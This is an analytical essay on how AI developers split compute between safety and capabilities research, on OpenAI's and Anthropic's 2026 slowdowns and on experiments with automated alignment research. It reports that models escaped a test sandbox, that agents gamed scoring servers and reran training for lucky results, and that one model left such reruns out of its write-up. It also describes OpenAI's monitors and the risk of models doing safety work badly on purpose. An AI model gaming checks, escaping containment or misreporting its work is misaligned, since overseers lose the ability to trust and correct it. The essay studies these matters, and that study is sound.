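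The filing also weakens the excuse that a developer can't spare more compute for safety because it has to serve the customers who pay for everything. At Anthropic, paying customers account for at most slightly more than a quarter of compute spending. If the company raised safety's share of R&D compute from 6% to 10% without taking any from customers, other research would lose about 4% of its compute. Under Gan's assumption that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, capabilities research would be only about 2% slower at any given date and level of capability.

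Anthropic could probably move more of its compute to safety. According to Gan, the company describes its compute in the filing as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. Safety isn't a separate item on this list. Anthropic also states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so others inside or outside the company would use any compute it gives to safety.

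The filing's figure of 62% for 2025 is just below the 64% at which Gan's model starts to take compute from capabilities research, and its figure of 73% for 2026 is well above that threshold. This suggests that Anthropic should now slow its capabilities research rather than take compute from its customers.

This conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety research. If those together took more than 9 percentage points, the share for capabilities research could be below 64% after all. Gan acknowledges that free users and internal use could make this difference. Funding for safety research could therefore depend on how many people use Claude for free, which seems a poor basis for the decision.

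Anthropic's total compute spending doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, so it roughly quadrupled in a year. If R&D compute grew at the same rate and prices stayed the same, 6% of it in July 2026 bought as much as 24% would have bought a year earlier. This growth is encouraging if safety needs a fixed amount of knowledge, but not if safety has to keep up with capabilities, because a constant share would have quadrupled the compute for capabilities research as well.

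Totals change at other companies too. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025. If OpenAI had given safety research 3% of all its compute in both years, safety's share of R&D would have risen from 4% to 6% only because the company was serving more customers. A rising safety share is therefore good news only if the total it is measured against hasn't shrunk.

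### Staff numbers and published papers

When developers don't publish compute figures, people often count safety staff or safety papers instead. These counts are easier to find but are worse measures of how a company divides its automated research capacity.

The staff numbers are old and imprecise. Kokotajlo's count of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers is more than two years out of date and covers only one kind of safety research. A count that included people who work on misuse, security or content rules would be much larger, and companies have good reason to prefer it.

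Automation makes headcount even less informative. The number of people was a reasonable guide to the amount of work before agents could do much research. But if ten safety researchers each use $600 worth of agents a day, roughly OpenAI's median, and ten capabilities researchers each use $7,000 worth, like its heavier users, the capabilities team has more than eleven times as much AI labour.

Compute and headcount are best read together, because only headcount shows how many people are available to judge the agents' work. A developer that reported a rising share of compute for safety and a shrinking safety staff would be giving its agents more to do while leaving fewer people to notice their mistakes.

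Published papers have a more serious problem, because companies choose what to publish. A paper on a better training method helps competitors, so developers tend to keep such work secret. A paper on interpretability gives away less and improves the company's reputation. If a developer with 40 safety projects and 200 capabilities projects published 30 safety papers and 20 capabilities papers, safety would account for 60% of its papers but only a sixth of its projects.

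A team can also keep publishing papers while it is short of resources, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did in December 2023. Anyone who judged the team by its publications that month would have thought it was doing well.

Agents will probably make paper counts an even less reliable measure of progress on safety. If a safety team can produce ten times as many write-ups with the same people, the count mostly reflects how easy papers are to write. But outsiders can read a paper and judge whether the result is good. They can't do that with a percentage of compute, which would be the same whether the experiments had succeeded or failed.

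### Developers that publish no share

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much compute OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI use for research, training and serving models. Of these five leading developers, only Anthropic appears to have published the share of its research compute that goes to safety.

An outsider could roughly estimate how much compute a company's safety researchers get from three numbers: Epoch AI's estimate of the company's total compute, the fraction used for R&D, and the safety share. This is now possible for Anthropic for one week in July, but the safety share is missing for the other four companies. It would be unwise to guess their shares from Anthropic's, because the companies differ in how much they sell, how much they train and how seriously they take the risk.

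Anthropic hopes to keep publishing its measurements, according to IT之家. Even one more estimate made the same way would show whether safety's share is keeping up as Claude takes over more of the research. Lifland wants every frontier developer to report its compute use regularly and have outside auditors verify the reports.

Companies have a reason not to publish their safety share until they are required to. Anthropic invited criticism by publishing a figure as low as 6%, and a competitor that devotes 1% to safety can avoid the same criticism by publishing nothing. Even a competitor that devotes 10% might hesitate, because most readers would first notice the 90% that went to other work.

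## What happened when companies held back capabilities research

Anthropic's 6% comes from a week in July 2026 when the company was running at full speed. On the last day of that week, July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training models because it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. More restrictions followed over the next month, and OpenAI later published data on what happened to the compute. In November, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model. Both episodes give some idea of where research capacity goes when a developer blocks its usual use.

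### OpenAI's pause

In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for risky tests, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI tightened security throughout its research systems. It restored the training service with significant new restrictions, then reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

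The restrictions heavily affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, while the company used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the model's behavior. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman said that the slowdown would affect later releases and that OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon.

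During the recovery, many workloads had to wait until OpenAI could move them to the hardened systems, and the company moved safety and alignment work first. So for a few weeks, some safety researchers could use the newest models while some of their colleagues could not. A published safety share would not reflect this advantage, because the advantage concerns who gets access and when.

OpenAI reported that between July 20 and August 6, most of the reinforcement learning compute for Astra, its next major model, went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. This is the best evidence from either company that holding back capabilities research moved compute towards safety. But total compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply over the same period, so safety may have had a larger share of a much smaller total. Testing whether a sandbox can contain a model is also different from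 learning how to make a model that wouldn't try to escape.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, because a model that breaks out of its sandbox is a security and legal problem for the company that trains it. The pause is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would behave when the danger falls mainly on other people.

### Where Astra's compute went

On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. In response, OpenAI required Astra to run in more secure research environments.

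In the following week, the compute allocated to Astra models fell by a further 59.2%, while the compute allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. These percentages are enough to work out how the compute was divided. Let A be the compute that Astra models used before the new restrictions, and B the compute that other models used. Then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

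so B is about 2.9 times A. Astra had about a quarter of the compute in the data, and the total fell by only about 2%.

| Compute for reinforcement learning | Before the restrictions | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The 85% is approximate, but the total would have fallen only slightly in either case, by about 3% with an offset of 80% and about 1% with an offset of 90%.

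OpenAI interprets this as substitution, with researchers who could no longer use Astra running experiments on other models instead. This fits what staff told the company informally. OpenAI concludes that "compute remains valuable and flexible" when new controls are introduced, and that debates about slowing AI down should cover what else the affected compute could be used for. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* argues that since the restriction achieved so little inside a company that wanted it to work, voluntary slowdowns elsewhere might achieve just as little.

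That may be too harsh, because the restriction was meant to contain a dangerous model, and how the other chips were used didn't matter for that purpose. But it looks like a weak way to slow capabilities research. Researchers can test a new training method on an older model, and if it works there, it may well work on the newest one. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after it tightened the restrictions.

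By contrast, the July shutdown sharply reduced total compute for reinforcement learning until teams had adapted. This would make sense if many models relied on the same training service, because researchers can switch to another model if they lose one but have to wait for a replacement if they lose the system for running experiments. However, OpenAI's data cover only reinforcement learning, so the chips freed in July may have gone to other kinds of training or to customers.

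### Did safety research get the compute?

OpenAI has not published how much of the compute that moved in August went to safety research, so the share could be anywhere from almost none to most of it.

The move may have taken compute away from safety. More than half of Astra's compute between July 20 and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements. If that was also true just before the new restrictions, those tests used at least 12.7 of the 100 units in the table. A week later, Astra had only 10.4 units in total. On that assumption, the tests shrank by at least 2.3 units, even if OpenAI used Astra for nothing else. Perhaps the tests had finished. The overall effect on safety depends on what researchers did with the extra 12.8 units they used on other models.

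Altman said in August that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and its new monitoring systems. He gave no amounts. His statement supports the view that alignment research gained something from the slowdown, but it combines two uses of compute that contribute to safety in quite different ways.

Alignment research may help with the next model, while monitoring catches bad behavior by the current one. In OpenAI's new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and its available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity.

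The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, use tools. Since August 7 it has also covered every other use of Astra with tools. Monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it covers, meaning the compute used to run a model rather than update it.

That could be a lot of compute. If monitored inference took 30 of every 100 units of OpenAI's R&D compute, monitoring would need another 6 units, about as much as Anthropic's estimate for all of its safety research. The 30 is only an illustration, because The Next Web notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors.

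Monitoring also slows research. If a developer with a fixed number of chips monitors everything run on them, monitoring takes about 17% of its compute. Under Gan's square-root assumption, capabilities research would be about 9% slower, a bigger loss than in the earlier example where five percentage points of compute moved from capabilities to safety.

But monitoring, like Anthropic's safety classifiers, needs more compute as the activity it checks grows. It makes capabilities research safer to carry out, and OpenAI was right to use it, but counting it as compute moved from capabilities research to safety research would be a mistake.

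### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic at first saw no need to follow OpenAI. It claimed in August that its safety guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

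The clearest change was in staffing. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment and security. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 others to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. That is at least four times as many people as OpenAI's Superalignment team seems ever to have had. The reassigned staff also know how to build frontier models.

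Not all of the 100 will do safety research, though. The delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Fixing a flaw that would let someone steal the model makes the world safer, but it doesn't help researchers align the next one. How much the move helped alignment research depends on how many of the 100 went to work on it.

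It is less clear where the chips went. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. In a footnote that Rojas quotes, Amodei says he expects this research to "make up some (but far from all) of the delay." Chips that would have trained the new model could run smaller experiments, as OpenAI's did in August, or serve customers or safety teams.

### Six weeks or three days

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project thinks the effect on dangerous capabilities is tiny. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the delay postpones these capabilities by two to three days, but adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher.

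The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other R&D continues, so researchers keep finding better training methods and the run that starts in January can use six weeks of improvements that a November run would have missed. Anthropic also keeps adding chips. The main lasting setback comes from doing without the new model's help for a while, though the company can still use previous models for research.

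Lifland's estimate of two to three days is only 5 to 7% of six weeks, which means that Anthropic eventually recovers nearly all of the lost time. Amodei says it will not come close to recovering all of it. They may be describing different delays, since a company could release its next model a month late and still reach a much more dangerous model, several generations later, only a few days behind schedule. Customers and competitors would notice the delay to the next model, but the delay to the more dangerous model matters more for the risk of losing control.

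Lifland's number deserves some caution because it comes from the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress. The group also favours a different policy, a cap on research compute, so it has a stake in finding that other measures do little. (Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.) Still, OpenAI's August data show how easily researchers can continue when they lose one model. Delaying one training run disrupts them even less, because they keep everything they already had.

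### First use of a new model

Anthropic also announced an experiment in giving safety researchers early access to new models. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The rule covers only this kind of research, so safety researchers can use the model from the first day, both to test it for problems and to help with their own experiments.

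Waiting for a new model sets capabilities research back only slightly as long as the older models are nearly as good. Suppose the new model would let researchers get 10% more done each day. In two weeks with the old model, they do what would have taken about 12.7 days with the new one, so a two-week wait sets them back about 1.3 days. If the new model would double their output, the same wait sets them back seven days.

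In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model and found modest delays to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They give the same explanation, that a company that has to wait keeps using its best deployed model, which is only slightly behind. The table shows their results beside Lifland's.

| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay |
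|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for new models | Full automation of AI R&D | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for new models | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for new models | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for new models | Full automation of AI R&D | About 2 months |
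| 60- to 90-day wait for new models | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait for new models | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The delays add up because the wait applies to each new model and each late model delays the next. Lifland generously assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Anthropic has promised its 14-day wait only as an experiment, and only for models that advance the frontier. All these estimates are highly uncertain, and their agreement is little evidence that they are right because they come from the same forecasting model.

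If an older model is almost as good for capabilities research, waiting for the new one slows that research only slightly, but using the new model first probably gives safety research only a small head start. If the new model raises output by 10%, two weeks of exclusive use gives safety researchers about a day and a half of extra work per model.

It is probably more useful as a chance to test the model before its agents start working throughout the company's research systems. OpenAI's experience over the summer shows why such testing would be worthwhile. The LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a company could use a new model internally only for safety testing until the wait ends. It suggests starting with 10 days and perhaps increasing this to 90, since some problems take longer to find,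 such as those that appear only when many agents work together or one agent works for a long time.

That rule would favour testing over safety research, because safety teams couldn't use the new model as a research assistant either. Anthropic's version lets them use it but doesn't require it. A 14-day head start helps safety teams very little if they have no compute to run the model or no experiments ready.

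The starting point of the wait also has to be chosen carefully, because developers save many versions of a model during training, and a company could put an early one to work before training officially ends. Under annawang's proposal, a company would have to file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor before the wait for that version could begin.

### Why only 14 days?

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow capabilities down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up." This is close to the argument for a safety share, except that Amodei would change the speed of capabilities research as well as the effort put into safety.

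In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks AI can be built safely. He also believes in what he calls a race to the top, where a leading company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. On this view, the 14-day wait could do some good even if its direct effect is small, provided that competitors adopt it too. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown, agrees that practising the technique is worthwhile.

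Amodei recommends that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, but his own company has adopted less than a quarter of that. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. The models of an AI race would predict this.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this indefensible. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He supposes that humanity is six more generations of Claude away from the point of no return, and calculates that waiting 14 days for each would delay that point by only 84 days. This overstates the delay, because he assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Gould and Bostock assume that research continues during the waits and calculate a delay of 37 days, though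 to a slightly different endpoint.

Whether Häggström or Amodei is right depends mostly on how dangerous the next few models are and how rivals would respond if Anthropic stopped. The two companies' slowdowns offer little evidence on either question.

### Checking a slowdown from outside

OpenAI's figures on substitution are fairly believable, because they make its own restrictions look less effective. But they cover one company's reinforcement learning for a single week, just after a security crisis. Chips might move less easily between pretraining runs. The total might also have fallen further if the restrictions had lasted for months and researchers had run out of good experiments for the other models.

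Outsiders have less evidence for judging Anthropic's pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as in any normal cycle. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that someone would blow the whistle. Reassigning over 100 people also makes a fake pause less likely. But the public took ten months to learn that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of compute, and a six-week pause would be long over if exposing it took that long.

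Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also wanted companies to use the extra time to put serious preventative controls in place.

The companies could already publish much better evidence on how they use that time. OpenAI knows that most of Astra's compute in late July went to safety and security tests, so it must have some record of what its runs are for. It could publish the same breakdown for the compute that moved to other models in August. Anthropic could repeat its July estimate for a week in December. That week's total would include no large pretraining run, so safety's share should rise somewhat even if safety teams get no extra chips. If the share stayed near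 6%, Anthropic would have moved people to safety during the delay but left most of the freed compute to other work.

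## Experiments on what automated labour achieves in safety research

Giving safety teams more chips and agents makes models safer only if the agents can do useful safety research. Anthropic tested this twice in 2026, and both times the agents outscored experienced people. Agents did far worse in two tests of general AI research, one of which included a safety research question.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

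In Anthropic's first experiment, in April 2026, AI agents looked for better methods of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a model with a supervisor less capable than it is. Human feedback training depends on people's judgments of a model's answers. If a model becomes much smarter than its judges, some of their judgments will be wrong, and the model may learn their mistakes instead of what they wanted. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment, which used a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the superhuman AI. The Superalignment team used the same setup in December 2023, and its former co-leader, Jan Leike, also worked on the new study.

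The weak teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the strong student had four billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The student never saw the correct answers during training, only the teacher's guesses. Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

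The ceiling is the score the student reaches if researchers train it on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, the gap is 20 percentage points. A student that reaches 65% after learning from the teacher has recovered 5 of the 20 points, or 0.25 of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher recovers 0.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best result was 0.23, which means the student in the example above would be right 64.6% of the time. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or about 800 agent-hours in total. Their best method scored 0.97, which means the student would be right 79.4% of the time. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

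Each agent had its own closed workspace, where it could propose an idea, train models and send predictions to a server that returned a score. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without different starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and got a little under three times the human score. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Agents that could choose their own procedure first ran tests that needed little compute, and saved the long training runs for ideas that passed.

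The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two researchers, because they tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The researchers also spent less time, 112 hours if they worked eight-hour days, which is about a seventh of the agents' total. But at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its second study, those 112 hours would cost $16,800, and the agents recovered four times as much of the gap for roughly the same money.

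### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods to the test. To see whether the methods would work on other tasks, Wen and colleagues applied two of the best to judging answers to maths problems and judging computer code. They adjusted settings but didn't change the methods themselves.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the top method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths and 0.47 in coding. The coding result was still twice as good as that of the best human-tuned method. The second method scored 0.75 in maths but made coding results worse.

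The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. So the test doesn't show how the best method would do on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that they implemented the method too crudely, and they may be right. But a method makes the public safer only if it works on models that people use, and this one hasn't yet.

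### Gaming the score

Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. In the maths task, one agent found that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. In the coding task, where the student was supposed to judge whether a program worked, agents ran the program to find out. Some repeated the same training with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

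Wen and colleagues tried hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating but predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, and the top method's success in maths is good evidence that it didn't cheat. But the researchers had designed the tasks themselves and were studying nine agents closely. A safety team that ran a thousand agents on a hundred problems would probably miss more cheating.

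### Fixing ten known failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used more practical problems. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help).

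Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Their score combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when improvement is uneven. A method that closed 80% of the gap to perfect behaviour on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in technical AI safety to spend up to eight hours proposing their own methods. The participants submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human participants.

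This comparison is again uneven, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a direct comparison. Another result from the same study is more convincing. They started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. This suggests that agents don't need an expert to choose their direction on problems of this kind.

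These fixes are also cheap. Running five agents for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each in model use, cost less than $1,000 per failure, not counting the chips that trained the small models. Any large developer could pay for this without changing the share of research capacity it gives to safety. A larger share would produce more fixes only if someone also supplied more failures with trustworthy benchmarks.

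The fixes may have side effects. Chen and colleagues' check on general abilities could only detect losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. The models' scores on following instructions fell after the fixes for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that chance explains why all ten scores fell. Customers would notice a drop of that size, and a company might decline to use the fix as a result.

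The study's last test was the most relevant to developers. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. With the best one, which used only about 2,400 training examples, the model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8 scores 72%.

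That is much more encouraging than April's half a point, although the two tests involved different problems. The main weakness is that Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. Anthropic's full training presumably also protects against many things the audit doesn't cover.

Cheating was rarer than one might expect from the April study. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and in most cases an agent had just retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the monitor was itself a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have overlooked the same things as the agents it was checking. Chen and colleagues have since given the study a more accurate title, which drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

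### Two tests that went badly

Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a useful training method from scratch (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch chose a technique that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and gave the same problem to two models that had never seen the technique. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

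On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Newer models, which had probably seen the human paper in training, did better but still didn't match the human method.

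In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two research teams' unpublished papers, then asked researchers from those teams to grade the results as they would conference submissions. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and chips for experiments. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agents' papers received a 2 and a 1, both of which mean rejection.

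The paper that got a 2 was on a safety question from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The agent's first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the human team's early ideas, but it settled on an approach after five of the 42 hours it had planned for exploration. David Africa, one of the human researchers, called its experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent did produce one minor finding of interest, that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

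The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they failed at deciding what would count as a good answer. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger allocation wouldn't have helped.

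Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this bias. When the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems appeared, but this agent spent its money too fast instead of too slowly.

### Why the percentages don't compare

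Anthropic's 97% and Epoch AI's 15% are percentages of different things, so comparing them does not show that agents are better at safety research than at capabilities research. The 97% is a share of the gap between a weak model and a strong model's ceiling, while the 15% is a share of what a human invention achieved. By Epoch AI's measure, the April agents would score about 420%, because 0.97 is 4.2 times the human result of 0.23.

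| Study | Agents' task | Feedback during the work | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Train a strong model with a weak teacher | Unlimited scores | Two people tuning known methods for a week | 0.97 against 0.23 |
| Chen and colleagues | Correct ten known failures | A score for each method | Ideas from 28 researchers, with no chance to revise | Agents ahead on all seven failures compared |
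| Owen and Bye | Invent a training method | Scores from training runs | A successful published invention | 15% of the gain for one model, none for the other |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer two open research questions | Reviews written by AI | The standard of a top conference | Both papers rejected |

The experiments measured their agents against different human work, which explains much of the difference in results. Epoch AI chose its invention because it had worked, so its agents were competing with one of the field's better recent ideas. Wen and colleagues' agents only had to beat what two people could do in a week with older ideas. If two Epoch AI staff had spent a week on its problem, they might well have achieved nothing either.

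Epoch AI's agents failed even with a clear score, perhaps because they started from a strong baseline that left fewer easy gains. Chen's study and Kirgis's make the most useful comparison because both used Claude Opus 4.8. The model beat safety researchers' proposals on benchmarks but couldn't write an acceptable paper on a safety question that had no benchmark. This isn't a controlled experiment, because the software around the model differed, but it suggests that the kind of task matters more than whether the task belongs to safety.

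All of these agents are already out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that, in METR's tests of public models, the abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with stronger models, which would be a better guide than either paper to what newer agents can achieve in safety research.

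### Why safety results are harder to check

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith calls AI that can match top human experts at alignment research a crucial milestone. He thinks the difficulty of evaluating such research is one of the main obstacles to reaching it safely, along with scheming models and a shortage of time or resources. He expects empirical research, which relies on experiments, to be easier to automate than conceptual research. A conceptual question might be whether a training method that works today would still work on a system much smarter than its trainers.

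Capabilities researchers can usually tell whether a new method works by training a model, running a benchmark, and eventually seeing whether customers pay for the result. If the method fails, they lose some time and money and try another. Alignment researchers want to know what a powerful model would do if it had a real chance to cause a catastrophe, but they can't test this by giving it that chance.

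In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, where they can't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a picture. The dangerous ones are those that humans systematically misjudge. They think alignment has more of these than capabilities research does, because alignment researchers have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests and deliberately misaligned small models, and then judge what the results imply about the real thing.

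People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an agent's could be harder to catch. Training on human approval teaches an agent to produce work that looks right to people, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people overlook. Agents also make errors that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.

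People can draw the wrong conclusion from research when they combine its results, even if the research is correct. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. Agents with the same weights and training are more likely than a varied group of people to share an assumption, and they can produce papers much faster than anyone can trace which assumptions the papers have in common.

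Science normally corrects such errors over time. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light, until experiments changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers will have time to correct their errors, because a developer that wrongly concludes a model is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

All of this can happen even when agents aren't deliberately doing poor work. Carlsmith fears that a misaligned model might do poor safety work on purpose, which would be hardest to notice in the same cases, where developers have no independent score and have to rely on the agent's own account.

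Slow checking also limits how much a safety team gains from agents. As a made-up example, suppose a person takes 40 hours to produce a result in either field, then 2 hours to check a capabilities result or 10 hours to check a safety result. If agents take over all of the production, the same people can get through 21 times as many capabilities results (42/2) but only 5 times as many safety results (50/10). Extra chips don't raise this limit. A safety team that has reached it needs more people who can check results, or a faster way to check them.

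### How far the argument goes

Open-ended work is a problem for capabilities research too. The second question in Kirgis's study was how to detect when the data going into a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. This question was not specific to safety, and the agent's paper on it got the lower of the two grades. So automation favours capabilities only to the extent that a larger share of capabilities research than of safety research comes with a score. Bowkis and colleagues are probably right that a larger share does, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

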